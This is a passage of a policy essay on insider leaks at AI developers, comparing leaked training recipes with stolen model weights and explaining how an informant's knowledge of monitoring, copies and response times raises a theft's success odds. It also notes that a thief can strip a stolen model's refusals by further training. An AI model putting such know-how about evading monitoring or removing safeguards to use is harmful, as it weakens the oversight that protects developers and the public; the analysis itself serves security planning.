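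An expert could explain the core of DeepSeek's method in a minute or two. The method seems to have resembled OpenAI's, since Mark Chen, a senior research leader there, wrote that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. If so, a capable team may need to hear very little. DeepSeek already knew from the public announcement of o1 that the approach worked and roughly what kind of training to use.

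DeepSeek's paper also describes two approaches that failed: rewarding individual steps of the reasoning, and searching through many partial solutions, as some game-playing programs do. If OpenAI had already tried and abandoned the same ideas, an informant could have told DeepSeek so in one sentence and saved it the work.

However, the 130 days are a poor measure of how long the work took. In February 2024, seven months before o1-preview appeared, DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeekMath* described the reinforcement learning procedure that R1 uses. DeepSeek was already trying to improve mathematical reasoning this way, and might have arrived at something like R1 without OpenAI's announcement.

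DeepSeek may also have had more information than the announcement provided. OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had seen evidence of DeepSeek using the outputs of OpenAI's models to train its own, but did not publish it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's success partly to distillation from reasoning models, but do not say whose.

R1 is also only one case, and it is famous because DeepSeek succeeded. Other teams presumably read the same announcement and took longer or gave up. Besides, users of o1-preview could see its main idea, so R1 is weak evidence of how quickly a competitor could find a hidden change to the training process without an informant.

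### AI agents as a source of skill

DeepSeek had excellent engineers, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that a recipient without enough engineering talent may find a stolen secret hard to use. Such a recipient could still sell the secret to someone better equipped, they add. AI agents could make up for some of the missing talent, and several groups have tested how well agents rebuild research from a description.

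In *PaperBench*, an early test from OpenAI, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked agents to replicate from scratch 20 papers from a leading machine learning conference, and divided the work into 8,316 separately graded items. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0% on average, and the models did not outperform the machine learning PhDs who attempted some of the same papers. A year later, *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) reported an average of 33.73% for a system called AiScientist, which is clear progress, about 11 points above the strongest comparable baseline, but still well under half of the marks.

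A newer test separates running someone's code from rebuilding a method. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to reproduce one result from each of 100 papers from a 2025 conference. The best success rate was 41% for papers that came with code, data and weights, 27% when there were no weights and the agent had to train the model, and 15% when there was no code either and the agent had to rebuild the method from the paper.

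A conversation with Ruth would put the recipient in the last of these positions, with a less complete description than a paper gives. But she could help with the agents' most common mistake, made in 63 of 400 runs, of writing out the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Agents that successfully rebuilt a method first checked the rebuilt component against a figure in the paper. Ruth might remember what results to expect partway through, including some that her team never wrote down.

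RECLAIM probably underestimates what the best agents can do. Salunkhe and colleagues left out the GPT, Claude and Gemini models because of their cost, and gave each agent only one attempt per paper. They also did not ask human experts to reproduce the results on the same hardware, so some failures may be due to the papers or to chance. The experiments took no more than 96 hours on a single high-end AI chip. Training a frontier model takes far more computation, and the scores do not measure how well agents would handle problems that appear only at that scale.

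The form of the description may matter as much as its length. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, used a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. They gave agents the program behind one record, sometimes with hints about how the next record-holder had improved it, and calculated how much of the improvement each agent recovered:

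share recovered = (old record − agent's time) ÷ (old record − new record)

If the old record was ten minutes and the new one eight, an agent that took nine had recovered half of the improvement. Without hints, the agents recovered less than 20% of the improvement on average. OpenAI's o3-mini recovered 40% to 43% when the hint was pseudocode, a simplified outline of a program's steps, and 16% to 26% when it was a prose description. Ruth's account over dinner would be closer to the prose description, unless her listener knew enough to press her for each step.

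These 2025 results are now out of date. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 experiment on the same contest in which agents reportedly beat a human baseline. The effect of different kinds of hint may also have changed.

Kirgis and colleagues' own test gave agents much less information. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent using Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, and further credit for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the researchers who wrote those papers reviewed both results and rejected them, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways.

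The agents' main weakness was judgement. They proposed directions close to those the human authors had taken, then dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model credit unspent.

An informant could help with this. Ruth knows roughly how much effort her team's successful ideas took, so she could tell a recipient not to give up on a promising one after a single bad result. A recipient with capable agents and an informant might therefore do much better than the agents did alone.

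That remains a guess. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written what they were judging. None of these tests let an agent question the person who invented the method, as Ruth's listener can.

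## How a leaked training recipe compares with stolen weights

If Ruth's listener has a capable team and can use what she described, her employer has lost part of a training recipe. If a colleague had copied the weights instead, the company would have lost control of a finished model. RAND does not estimate which loss would do more harm. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say they do not try to "assess or quantify the impact of the theft of particular insights", and they leave each developer to decide which of its secrets are sensitive. But they do describe how the two losses differ, and other researchers have estimated how quickly training methods improve, which together make a rough calculation possible.

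### What the thief gets, and how long it lasts

Someone who steals a model's weights can immediately run the model, train it further or sell access to it, without doing any research first. *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with the lead author of RAND's study of weights, who also co-wrote its later study of algorithmic secrets. Nevo put the usual cost of running a large language model at less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), which he called negligible. A thief might also have to work out the model's exact architecture, which the weights do not always reveal, but he considered that a minor obstacle.

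Stolen weights also take the model out of its developer's control. A developer can watch how customers use a model and cut off anyone who misuses it, but it cannot watch a copy on someone else's computers. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but Nevo said a thief could remove those refusals with further training.

A leaked recipe takes longer to become useful than stolen weights, because Ruth's listener has to complete a training run before there is anything to use. But the same method can improve one model after another, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call a "generative advantage". Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. If an adversary had learned this method before its inventors published it, the adversary could have made every language model it trained from then on more useful.

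Weights lose value as better models appear. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests to place the models on one scale of capability. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, which is roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. A thief who stole the best model and never improved it would be about that far behind the new best model after a year.

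How much it matters that stolen weights become outdated depends on what the thief wants. Nevo accepted that it matters for competition between countries, although he thought a stolen model might still put a country years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. He was more worried about misuse, because if someone can use a stolen model to do something terrible, it hardly helps that the developer has a better one a few months later.

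Stolen weights can also help a thief build later models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that the weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them. The thief can also use distillation, training a smaller model on the stolen model's answers. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities and needed 3% of the computation. But distillation mainly reduces the computation needed for existing capabilities. On its own, it does not give the thief a way to train models better than the stolen one.

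A developer is more likely to notice stolen weights than a leaked recipe, because the weights file is so large, but it cannot reverse either loss. When someone published the weights of Meta's Llama model in 2023, Meta could not recall the copies. (Nevo did not consider this a major security event, because Meta was giving the weights to almost anyone who asked and planned to release them anyway.) A listener cannot unlearn a recipe either. The developer can partly make up for stolen weights by training a better model, but this works less well after a recipe leaks, because a recipient who knows the methods can train better models too. To regain its lead, the developer has to find methods that the recipient does not know.

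### Why people disagree about which matters more

RAND began with weights because, as Nevo explained, producing them takes computing power, data and algorithmic improvements, and a thief who copies the file avoids paying for any of these. He put the saving at hundreds of millions of dollars at least, and probably much more with staff and infrastructure included. He did not dismiss algorithmic secrets, and RAND's later study describes some of them as, in some respects, more strategically valuable than any single model.

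There is also an argument for protecting recipes first. This year's models will probably be obsolete within a few years, so losing one may do limited damage. But the methods researchers develop this year may be used in the far more capable models that follow. If so, a developer needs strong protection for its methods years before it needs equally strong protection for its weights. This argument depends on current methods staying in use, and nobody can tell in advance which ones will.

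Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in March 2025 that some secrets worth $100 million are only a few lines of code. This is plausible for a large developer, because a change that cut the computation for a $500 million training run by a fifth would save $100 million the first time the company used it. But the figure is Amodei's estimate, and Anthropic would benefit if governments helped to protect its secrets.

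The comparison depends on how likely each loss is, as well as how much harm it does. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid AI progress, Dean (2025) rates the security of weights and secrets separately and expects secrets to be significantly harder to defend. He estimates that around 1,000 employees of the leading American developer have broad access to its algorithmic secrets and could probably reproduce them from memory. He also assumes that about 0.5% of them, or five people, are already passing sensitive information to an adversary, as spies or under coercion.

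The 0.5% is an assumption, which Dean describes as roughly consistent with the rate of spying among the most important staff of the Manhattan Project. He also wrongly says that stealing secrets takes about a million times less bandwidth than stealing weights. The amounts he compares, one kilobyte and two terabytes, differ by a factor of two billion, which strengthens his argument. Even so, recipes may leak often and do modest damage each time, while theft of weights is rare and much worse.

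### What a four-month lead is worth

A compute-efficiency gain is the factor by which a better method cuts the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. If methods improve r-fold a year, and a leak lets the recipient catch up by g months, then

gain = r^(g/12)

saving = cost of the run × (1 − 1/gain)

Suppose the recipient is planning a training run that would cost $500 million with its present methods, and the leak closes a four-month gap. If methods improve 3-fold a year, the gain over four months, a third of a year, is the cube root of 3, or about 1.44. The recipient can then reach the same performance for $500 million ÷ 1.44, or about $347 million.

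| Improvement in methods per year | Gain from four months | Cost of the run after the leak | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.44 | $347 million | $153 million |
| 6-fold | 1.82 | $275 million | $225 million |
| 10-fold | 2.15 | $232 million | $268 million |
| 60-fold | 3.91 | $128 million | $372 million |

The first rate comes from an earlier study of models released between 2012 and 2023, and RAND uses it too. The 6-fold rate is Ho and colleagues' central estimate, and the 10-fold rate is the Epoch AI article's best guess. The highest rate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from AI.

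Raising the yearly improvement from 3-fold to 60-fold, a 20-fold increase, multiplies the saving by less than two and a half. The conclusion that a leak could be worth a nine-figure sum to a developer with a $500 million training run therefore does not depend on the highest estimate.

A thief who steals an equally good model saves the whole $500 million. A leaked recipe saves less than that on one run, but the recipient can reuse it. If methods improve 6-fold a year, the total saving passes $500 million on the third run of the same size. This takes four runs at the 3-fold rate and two at the 60-fold rate. These totals assume that the recipient would not have found the methods in the meantime without the leak.

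The choice of four months is also uncertain. Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other, which is a little over four months of progress at 0.55 units a year. In May 2026, Epoch AI similarly estimated that models with openly available weights were about four months behind the leading closed ones. Both figures measure a gap in capability, which can be very different from a gap in methods because a developer can make up for worse methods with more computation.

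Elon Musk's company xAI seems to have trained Grok 4 with much less efficient methods than OpenAI used for GPT-5. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly, but took around a fifth of the computation to train. If better methods explain the difference, xAI could have saved 80% of its training computation by learning them. Methods that improve 6-fold a year take almost 11 months to improve that much, so the gap in methods would have been far larger than the gap in capability. Epoch AI is not sure that the comparison reflects a real difference in methods.

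The formula counts only the final training run. A leak can also save the recipient money on experiments, but developers rarely disclose what those cost. DeepSeek's published figure for its V3 model, for example, left them out. If the recipient would have spent another $500 million on experiments and Ruth's account made a quarter of that spending unnecessary, the leak would save a further $125 million.

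### How researchers estimate the rate of improvement

The rates in the table differ so much partly because researchers calculate them in different ways. Ho and colleagues assume that a model's capability C depends on the computation F used in training and on the quality of its methods, b:

C = k × log F + b

The number k describes how much capability increases with more computation. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, each with four models of different sizes. Meta used the same recipe for every model in a generation, so any difference in capability within a generation should come from computation. The average k was 0.168.

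They then used this value to calculate b for the leading models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. To match a year's increase in capability through computation alone, a developer would need e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, times as much computation.

Small differences in k have a large effect on the result. The first two generations of Llama suggest annual rates of about 5-fold and 4-fold, but the third, Llama 3.1, suggests 20-fold. Computation appears to have helped the Llama 3.1 models less, so under the formula, methods account for more of the progress. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but kept it because they had no strong reason to exclude it. Across the three generations, they give a range from no improvement to 50-fold a year. In the four-month example, that is a saving of between nothing and $364 million.

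MIRI used a simpler method. It chose a score on a widely used index of AI performance, found the models that reached it with less computation than any earlier model, and measured how quickly the computation required fell. It repeated this for other scores, and the median rate was 16-fold a year. The 60-fold rate is an average in which the author used his own judgement to give some scores more weight. Overall, he expected a 20-fold rate the following year, with an 80% chance that the true rate would be between 2-fold and 200-fold.

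*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reports results for individual scores that range from about 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind who co-wrote the study by Ho and colleagues, argued in the comments that this wide spread shows the method is unreliable. He also suggested that two models with unusually wasteful training caused the high average. The author repeated the analysis without those models and got an average of 44-fold and the same median, and Shah withdrew this second objection.

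Shah still thought the estimate was too high. He pointed out that developers increasingly train models to do well on the tests themselves, and that newer models often use more computation when they answer, which a measure of training computation doesn't count. But he agreed that 3-fold was too low for the kind of progress MIRI was measuring.

MIRI measured catch-up, which is how quickly the computation needed to match an existing model falls. This includes gains from distillation and from knowing that a level of performance is possible. Ruth's listener can benefit from both without an informant, so the 60-fold rate probably overstates what Ruth can add. A second estimate by Ho and colleagues may be a better guide, since it uses only the models with the best methods at each point in time and excludes distilled ones. Its central value is 9-fold a year, which would make the four-month lead worth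 about $260 million, but it is still very imprecise, with a range from 3-fold to 40-fold.

### Data and scale

Even if we knew the rate of improvement accurately, we would not know how much a conversation can transfer. Epoch AI points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, and that a 10-fold annual improvement over that time would make the later model's methods about a million times more efficient. The two models' algorithms do not look different enough to explain such a large gain. Epoch AI suggests that much of the improvement came from better training data, and that some methods save more computation in larger runs.

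If data is responsible, a leaked recipe is worth less than the formula implies. Developers have moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered text and examples written by experts or generated by other models. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, and that one supplier, Surge AI, had annual revenue of more than $1 billion. Ruth can explain how her team selects and mixes its data, and perhaps name the suppliers, but the recipient must still produce or buy similar data.

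If half of the four-month gap is due to data that the recipient cannot obtain, the gain at the 6-fold rate falls from 1.82 to 1.35, and the saving falls from $225 million to $129 million. The result would be the same if the recipient could obtain all the data but Ruth knew only half of the methods.

The evidence on scale comes mainly from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and others, which Epoch AI summarises. The paper compares a modern transformer with an LSTM, the older kind of network it replaced. In small training runs of 10^15 arithmetic operations, the transformer needed 6.3 times less computation than the LSTM to reach the same performance. In runs 30 times larger, it needed 26 times less.

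If this trend continued to 10^23 operations, the total gain from better algorithms would exceed 20,000-fold. Most of that gain would come from the switch to the transformer and the Chinchilla result on how to divide computation between model size and data. On this view, the same secret can be worth far more to a developer with a large cluster than to one with a small cluster.

But Gundlach's team ran no experiment larger than 10^18 operations, so the 20,000-fold figure comes from extrapolating the trend across five orders of magnitude. The study also implies that algorithms have improved only 2.23-fold a year at the largest scale. At that rate, a four-month lead would save $117 million on the $500 million run, less than any of the figures in the table.

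Scale also affects how easily an outsider could find the method independently. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports on a review in which University of Chicago researchers found that the largest past algorithmic advances had needed a great deal of computation to develop and validate. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good in small tests but not in large ones. An outsider who can run only small tests may therefore be unable to tell which ideas are worth using.

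### Whether secrets would spread anyway

One objection to all of these figures is that training secrets do not stay secret, because researchers publish papers, move to competitors and make the same discoveries independently. If Ruth's listener would soon have learned the methods anyway, the leak may have changed very little.

The formula can account for this, because g is how much sooner the recipient learns the information because of the leak. If the recipient would have caught up in one month instead of four, the gain at the 6-fold rate is only 1.16, and the saving on the $500 million run falls from $225 million to $69 million.

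A short-lived secret may also become public before the recipient can use it. For example, a method with a gain of 1.2 saves $83 million on a $500 million run. If the recipient starts such a run every six months and everyone learns the method a month after the leak, the recipient has only a one-in-six chance of starting a run before then, so the leak is worth $14 million on average. If the method stays secret for two years, the recipient can use it in four runs and save $333 million.

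How long a secret stays valuable therefore matters about as much as the size of the gain. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that a secret may lose its value because something better replaces it or because someone else discovers it. They estimate that some secrets give an advantage for only weeks, while others might remain valuable for years, but they do not measure how many fall at each end of that range.

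Developers can take months or years to discover a training method. DeepSeek released R1 within months of o1-preview, having already worked on similar methods. In January 2020, Jared Kaplan and others published influential advice on how to divide computation between model size and training data. The Chinchilla paper, which showed that a different division worked better, did not appear until March 2022. During those 26 months, anyone who knew this could have trained better models for the same money than developers who followed the published advice.

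The two ideas differed in how much outsiders could see. Anyone could observe that o1-preview reasoned at length before answering, but nobody could tell from a model's answers how its developer had divided the computation. This fits the view that methods outsiders can't see stay secret longer, although two famous cases are weak evidence. Some developers may have discovered the better division before 2022 and kept it to themselves.

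Hiring spreads both kinds of knowledge. If Dean is right that about 1,000 people can reproduce a leading developer's secrets from memory, a competitor can legally hire some of them, although they may still owe their former employer confidentiality. Hiring helps developers that recruit from the same pool of researchers, and an informant may have little to add to what those developers learn this way. It is less useful to a foreign state that few of these researchers would agree to work for, and hardly useful to a criminal group.

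OpenAI apparently needed far less computation for GPT-5 than xAI did for Grok 4, even though the two companies recruit from much the same group of people and read the same papers. This also suggests that methods do not spread completely. Epoch AI likewise rejects the assumption that all developers have equally good algorithms and data at any given time. But the ten best models were only about four months apart, which is hard to explain unless useful ideas spread or several companies discover them independently.

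The objection is therefore strongest for ideas that users can observe and for recipients who can hire the developer's staff. It is weaker for a state-backed developer abroad that can't hire those staff and learns about a change to the training process that users can't see.

### Three possible recipients

A criminal group without large computing power would generally benefit much more from stolen weights than from a leaked training recipe. The group could remove the model's refusals and use it for fraud or hacking for as long as the model was good enough. It would still need to rent or buy enough hardware to run the model, which could be difficult if the model takes up terabytes. The group could do little with a recipe for training a frontier model except sell it.

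Methods applied after the main training run are an important exception. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that these can be cheap and simple enough for a small team, or even one person, to use on a publicly available model. They include further training on a narrow subject and software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. If Ruth revealed a method like this that greatly improved a model's ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks, a group with very little money could use it. Judging the leak by the computation it saved could then greatly understate the harm.

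A mid-sized developer would probably prefer the recipe. If it offered customers a stolen model, the owner might recognise it and sue. If it used a leaked recipe, it would be selling a model it had trained itself, and could claim to have found the recipe independently. A gain of 1.82 would let a developer with $50 million for a training run train a model that would otherwise have cost about $91 million. The developer may well be more than four months behind. If it were a full year behind, the 6-fold rate would let it use the same $50 million to train a model that would otherwise have cost $300 million.

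These figures are probably too high for such a company. It may not be able to afford the data the recipe requires, and its smaller runs would benefit less from methods that work best at scale. It may also be able to hire someone who knows the recipe. It could still use stolen weights privately to generate training data for its own models.

A state-backed developer with large clusters can make full use of either stolen weights or a leaked recipe. It can run a stolen frontier model on its own hardware immediately, including for military or intelligence work that the original developer would not allow. It also has the computing power, data and staff to apply a recipe to several generations of models. If export controls limit the number of advanced chips it can buy, a 1.82-fold gain helps its training runs as much as 82% more chips would. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly expect stolen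 methods to help countries offset hardware disadvantages.

For this recipient, stolen weights may become more valuable relative to a recipe as models improve. A recipe's usual advantage is that its methods can be reused after the weights are outdated. A model that can do AI research could help the thief discover new methods, so its weights would have some of the same lasting value. In Dean's forecast, China steals the weights of the most advanced American model in early 2027, when the leading models are already speeding up AI research and a lead can therefore compound.

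The two losses can also compound each other. If a state-backed developer had the weights and knew how Ruth's team improves a model after its main training run, it could apply those methods to the stolen copy. It would have a frontier model without paying to train one, and its continued improvements would make the copy become outdated more slowly.

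## How knowledge of the defences helps an attack on the weights

Unlike Ruth's account of training, Daniel's description of his employer's security is useful only if someone tries to steal the weights. It could then make the theft more likely to succeed.

### What an informant can say about the defences

The most useful facts about a developer's defences concern where the copies of the weights are, who can reach them, what the company monitors, and how quickly staff respond to an alarm.

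A developer probably has more than one copy of a model's weights. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND considers five settings in which a model needs protection: training, research, the company's internal use, its public service, and installations that another organisation runs on its own premises. Staff may also have made copies for backup or for an experiment. RAND lists additional, less secure copies as an attack vector, partly because a security team may not know they exist. Its examples come from outside AI. In one, thieves took a laptop on which an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs had stored records of 17.5 million veterans and serving personnel.

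Researchers may know more than the security team about forgotten copies of the weights, since they or their colleagues probably made them. The staff who run the infrastructure and its security know more about most other aspects of the defences.

| Information | What a researcher probably knows | What infrastructure and security staff probably know |
|---|---|---|
| Location of copies | Copies used in their own projects, including leftovers | All official copies and backups |
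| Who has access | Close colleagues who have it | The full list, and how people get onto it |
| Monitoring | That it exists, and which actions have led to questions | What triggers an alert, and who reads it |
| Response | Impressions from past incidents | Staffing, procedures and the results of drills |

This generalises from people's jobs, and a researcher who joined a company early may have built some of its infrastructure. But it suggests that, for this kind of leak, a developer should usually worry more about a talkative systems administrator than about Daniel.

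RAND's recommendations would widen the difference. RAND advises developers to tell employees that the company monitors their interactions with the weights, because this may deter them. But it recommends hiding some monitoring systems from most employees, along with decoys such as a fake copy of the weights that sets off an alarm when opened. If Daniel's employer had followed this advice, he might unknowingly send his listener to a decoy. However, many of the experts RAND consulted thought decoys were ineffective.

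### The standard calculation for a physical attack

Nuclear security specialists have a standard way to estimate how well a site would withstand an attack. Matter (2007), in *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems*, part of a training course by the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, gives the formula:

effectiveness = probability of interruption × probability of neutralisation

Interruption means that enough guards reach the attackers before they finish. Neutralisation means that the guards then stop them by capturing them, killing them or making them flee.

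An alarm helps guards interrupt a theft only if it goes off early enough. Suppose thieves have to pass a fence, a door and a vault, each with a sensor, and the guards take five minutes to arrive. The thieves need ten more minutes to finish after passing the fence, six after the door and two after the vault. An alarm at the vault is therefore too late. Matter calls the door the critical detection point, the last place where detection still gives the guards enough time.

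If the fence sensor detects intruders 50% of the time and the door sensor 80% of the time, both miss 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%, of the time. The probability of interruption is therefore 90%. If the guards, once they arrive, stop the thieves 90% of the time, effectiveness is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, and the attack succeeds 19% of the time.

Now suppose an informant tells the thieves about another route. It has the same sensors and takes just as long, but the guards need seven minutes to get there. An alarm at the door is now too late as well, so only the fence sensor gives the guards enough warning, and the probability of interruption falls to 0.5. Effectiveness falls to 0.45, and the attack succeeds 55% of the time. All the sensors still work, and the informant has not touched them.

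These numbers are invented, and the formula is easy to misuse. Matter warns that both probabilities must describe the same attack. Thieves who know how many guards to expect might bring more people, which would reduce the chance of neutralisation too. If that chance fell to 0.7, the attack would succeed 65% of the time. To save time, Matter's course also scored routes with a shortcut that he calls "now-discredited". In practice, analysts add details to the route and simulate the whole attack.

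The calculation also shows when an informant makes no difference. Matter defines a site's overall effectiveness as that of its weakest route, so an evaluator who had found the slower route would have scored the site at 0.45 before anyone talked. How much the informant helps depends on which route the thieves would otherwise have taken. If there were ten routes, nine of them strong, thieves who chose at random would succeed about 23% of the time, compared with 55% for thieves who had an informant. If all ten were equally strong, knowing which one to choose would not help them. A developer can therefore make informants less useful by strengthening its weakest route, even if it never identifies them.

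### What changes when the theft is digital

Someone who steals weights over a network may be in another country, where no guard can reach them. Staff can cut the connection and cancel a stolen password, but the thief can try again. If each attempt has a 19% chance of success, five attempts have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. If each has a 55% chance, two attempts have an 80% chance. These figures assume that the defences stay the same, but a failed attempt may well lead the developer to improve them.

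An attack can also last much longer. In the interview by Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo described one that began in 2019, in which hackers used software updates from the company SolarWinds to enter many organisations' networks. By one estimate, they had about 14 months of undetected access. In a theft like this, whether anyone notices the thief matters more than whether staff can respond in five minutes or seven. Information about monitoring may therefore be more useful to a digital thief than information about response times.

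Limiting outgoing data can restore the delay that walls and doors provide, because it makes a large file slow to steal. RAND suggests letting researchers run their own code on the weights but allowing each to take out only one gigabyte of results a month. It advises developers to assume that the useful part of the file is at most a tenth of the whole, since a compressed or incomplete copy might still work well. Even so, one person would need more than eight years to remove a tenth of a one-terabyte file. Daniel could tell his listener the exact limit without making the theft any faster.

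It is also harder to list every route into a large software system than to count the doors of a building, because nobody can be sure of finding every flaw in the software. RAND assumes that capable attackers know methods that security experts have not discovered. A developer therefore cannot be sure that it has found and strengthened its weakest route. An informant may not know the weakest route either, and a skilled attacker may find a weak route without inside help.

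Many attacks could combine physical and digital steps. Gordon and Wyss (2005), in *Comparison of Two Methods to Quantify Cyber and Physical Security Effectiveness*, pointed out that organisations increasingly use computers to run their physical security equipment, and argued that evaluators need methods for modelling how the two systems affect each other. An informant who knows only about a company's computer systems could therefore still help someone plan a break-in.

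### How RAND's study of weights treats insiders

The experts RAND interviewed for its 2024 study generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. RAND sets out five levels of security, each matched to a more capable class of attacker. Protection against insiders begins at the third level, and RAND says they are among the biggest remaining risks for a developer that stops at the second. RAND groups disgruntled employees with well-known criminal hackers and industrial spies because it thinks defending against each takes a similar investment.

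At the third level, RAND would let at most 100 people run their own code on the weights under an output limit, at most 50 work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 copy them. Some of the experts thought that weights could not be secure unless access was cut to the low tens of people, while others thought this was unnecessary or unworkable.

These limits apply to people who could take the weights, but many more people could describe how the company guards them. RAND scored how feasible each attack vector was for each class of attacker, and did not estimate how much such a description would help a thief. It counted an attack as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if other steps remained. So bribing Daniel to talk could count as a success, as could bribing someone to copy the weights file.

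The scores for vectors that involve people are also less certain than those for ordinary hacking, because the experts disagreed much more about them. Only two of the 32 interviewees specialised in insider threats, although others probably had relevant experience. The study is more than two years old, and developers may have changed their defences considerably since then.

### The break-in at Pelindaba

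In at least one serious break-in at a nuclear site, investigators and commentators suspected that the attackers had inside information. Shortly after midnight on 8 November 2007, four armed men entered Pelindaba, a site near Pretoria where South Africa stored hundreds of kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. They got past an electrified fence and spent about 45 minutes inside. They shot and wounded an employee in the emergency control centre. A second group tried to enter from another side and fled after exchanging fire with a guard. Neither group took any uranium.

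The evidence of inside help is much weaker. The state-owned company that runs Pelindaba described the four men as technically sophisticated and said they had known about the electronic security systems beforehand. Many commentators concluded that someone on the staff had helped them. But no court has convicted anyone of the attack, and there is no public proof that an informant existed. The intruders' aim is also unclear. South African officials have described the incident as a failed burglary, while some foreign observers suspected that the men were after the uranium.

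Even if the company was right about their prior knowledge, the men could have got it from a former employee, a contractor or their own observation of the site. If an employee did help them, that person may have done more than talk, for example by disabling equipment, which would have made them an active insider. Pelindaba therefore shows that armed intruders can get deep into a guarded nuclear site, but it is poor evidence of how much a passive insider can contribute.

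### Whether good defences need to be secret

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns its design, as long as the enemy does not have the key, the short piece of secret information that unlocks a particular message. Modern encryption follows this rule, known as Kerckhoffs's principle.

If the principle applied to all of a developer's defences, Daniel could describe everything except the keys and passwords without helping a thief. If his description did help, the developer would have had a weakness that someone else might have found anyway.

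It would also be unwise to count on everyone staying silent. In the interview by Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo imagined a chief executive who gives 50 employees full access to the weights and is 98% confident in each of them. If they act independently, the chance that at least one leaks the weights is almost two-thirds. More people know something about the defences than have full access to the weights. If 200 employees could each describe part of the defences, and each independently had a 99% chance of staying silent, the chance that at least one would talk would be 87%. Both sets of percentages are hypothetical, but the risk rises quickly as more people know.

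RAND applies much the same principle to testing. From its third level upwards, it wants outside experts to attack the system after receiving its design, its code and an employee's login details, which is more than most informants could reveal. RAND also recommends independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if all the others fail: two at the third level, four at the fourth and eight at the fifth.

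Developers already publish some of their security measures. In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it was limiting how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights. The announcement probably gave thieves little help, because such a limit works even against someone who knows about it.

However, a company's defences also depend on people, routines and exceptions, which are much harder to make safe to disclose than a cipher. Staff take holidays, get tired and develop habits. Networks do not always work as intended, either. One expert told RAND that supposedly isolated classified networks made unintended connections to the outside about 300 times a year. RAND's experts were also concerned about the special access that some companies allow for emergencies or legal compliance, because it bypasses many of the usual controls. An informant who knows about exceptions like these can tell a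 thief things that are not in the official design.

A developer can make some routines safer to disclose by randomising them. If guards patrol at random times, an informant can reveal how often they pass but not when they will next pass. Other facts can't be randomised, such as which engineers know how to repair a server.

RAND therefore also recommends some secrecy. At its fourth security level, developers should treat significant details of how they protect the weights as sensitive, and staff should discuss them only in secure places. The IAEA wants nuclear operators to protect computer systems that hold security information. Such secrecy is compatible with Kerckhoffs's principle if the developer first builds defences that should survive disclosure and uses secrecy only as an extra obstacle.

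### Repairing the defences after a leak

Kerckhoffs also wanted the users of a cipher to be able to change the key whenever they liked, and a developer can similarly change many of its defences. If Daniel's employer finds out what he said, it can move or delete copies of the weights, issue new passwords, and change what triggers an alert, which leaves his listener with an outdated description. Ruth's employer has no equivalent remedy, because a training method works just as well after the company learns that someone has disclosed it.

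Some leaked security details are easier to change than others. RAND cites a 2017 case in which a Heathrow Airport employee dropped an unencrypted USB stick in the street. It held details of security patrols, camera locations, and plans for protecting the Queen. An airport can change its patrols within a day, but moving cameras takes longer. An AI developer can replace a password in minutes but may need years to redesign a data centre. If an informant names the 20 experienced engineers who can copy the weights, the developer can't easily replace them either.

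A private conversation may leave no record, so the developer may not know that details of its defences have leaked. One remedy is to change those details on a schedule. If a developer does this every six months and a thief needs four months to prepare an attack, a leak is useful only if it happens in the first two months after a change. A leak at a random time would therefore have a one-in-three chance of being useful.

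Scheduled changes work best against a former employee or someone who talks only once. If Daniel keeps his job and keeps meeting his listener, he can report many of the changes as they happen. To stop that, the company has to find him or limit what he can learn. It has to act before the theft, because better defences cannot recover weights that a thief has already copied.

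## Where the nuclear category fits AI researchers and where it fails

Daniel fits the nuclear guide's category of helper because his description of the defences does harm only if someone else acts on it. Ruth is harder to classify because her account of the training recipe can do harm without a break-in.

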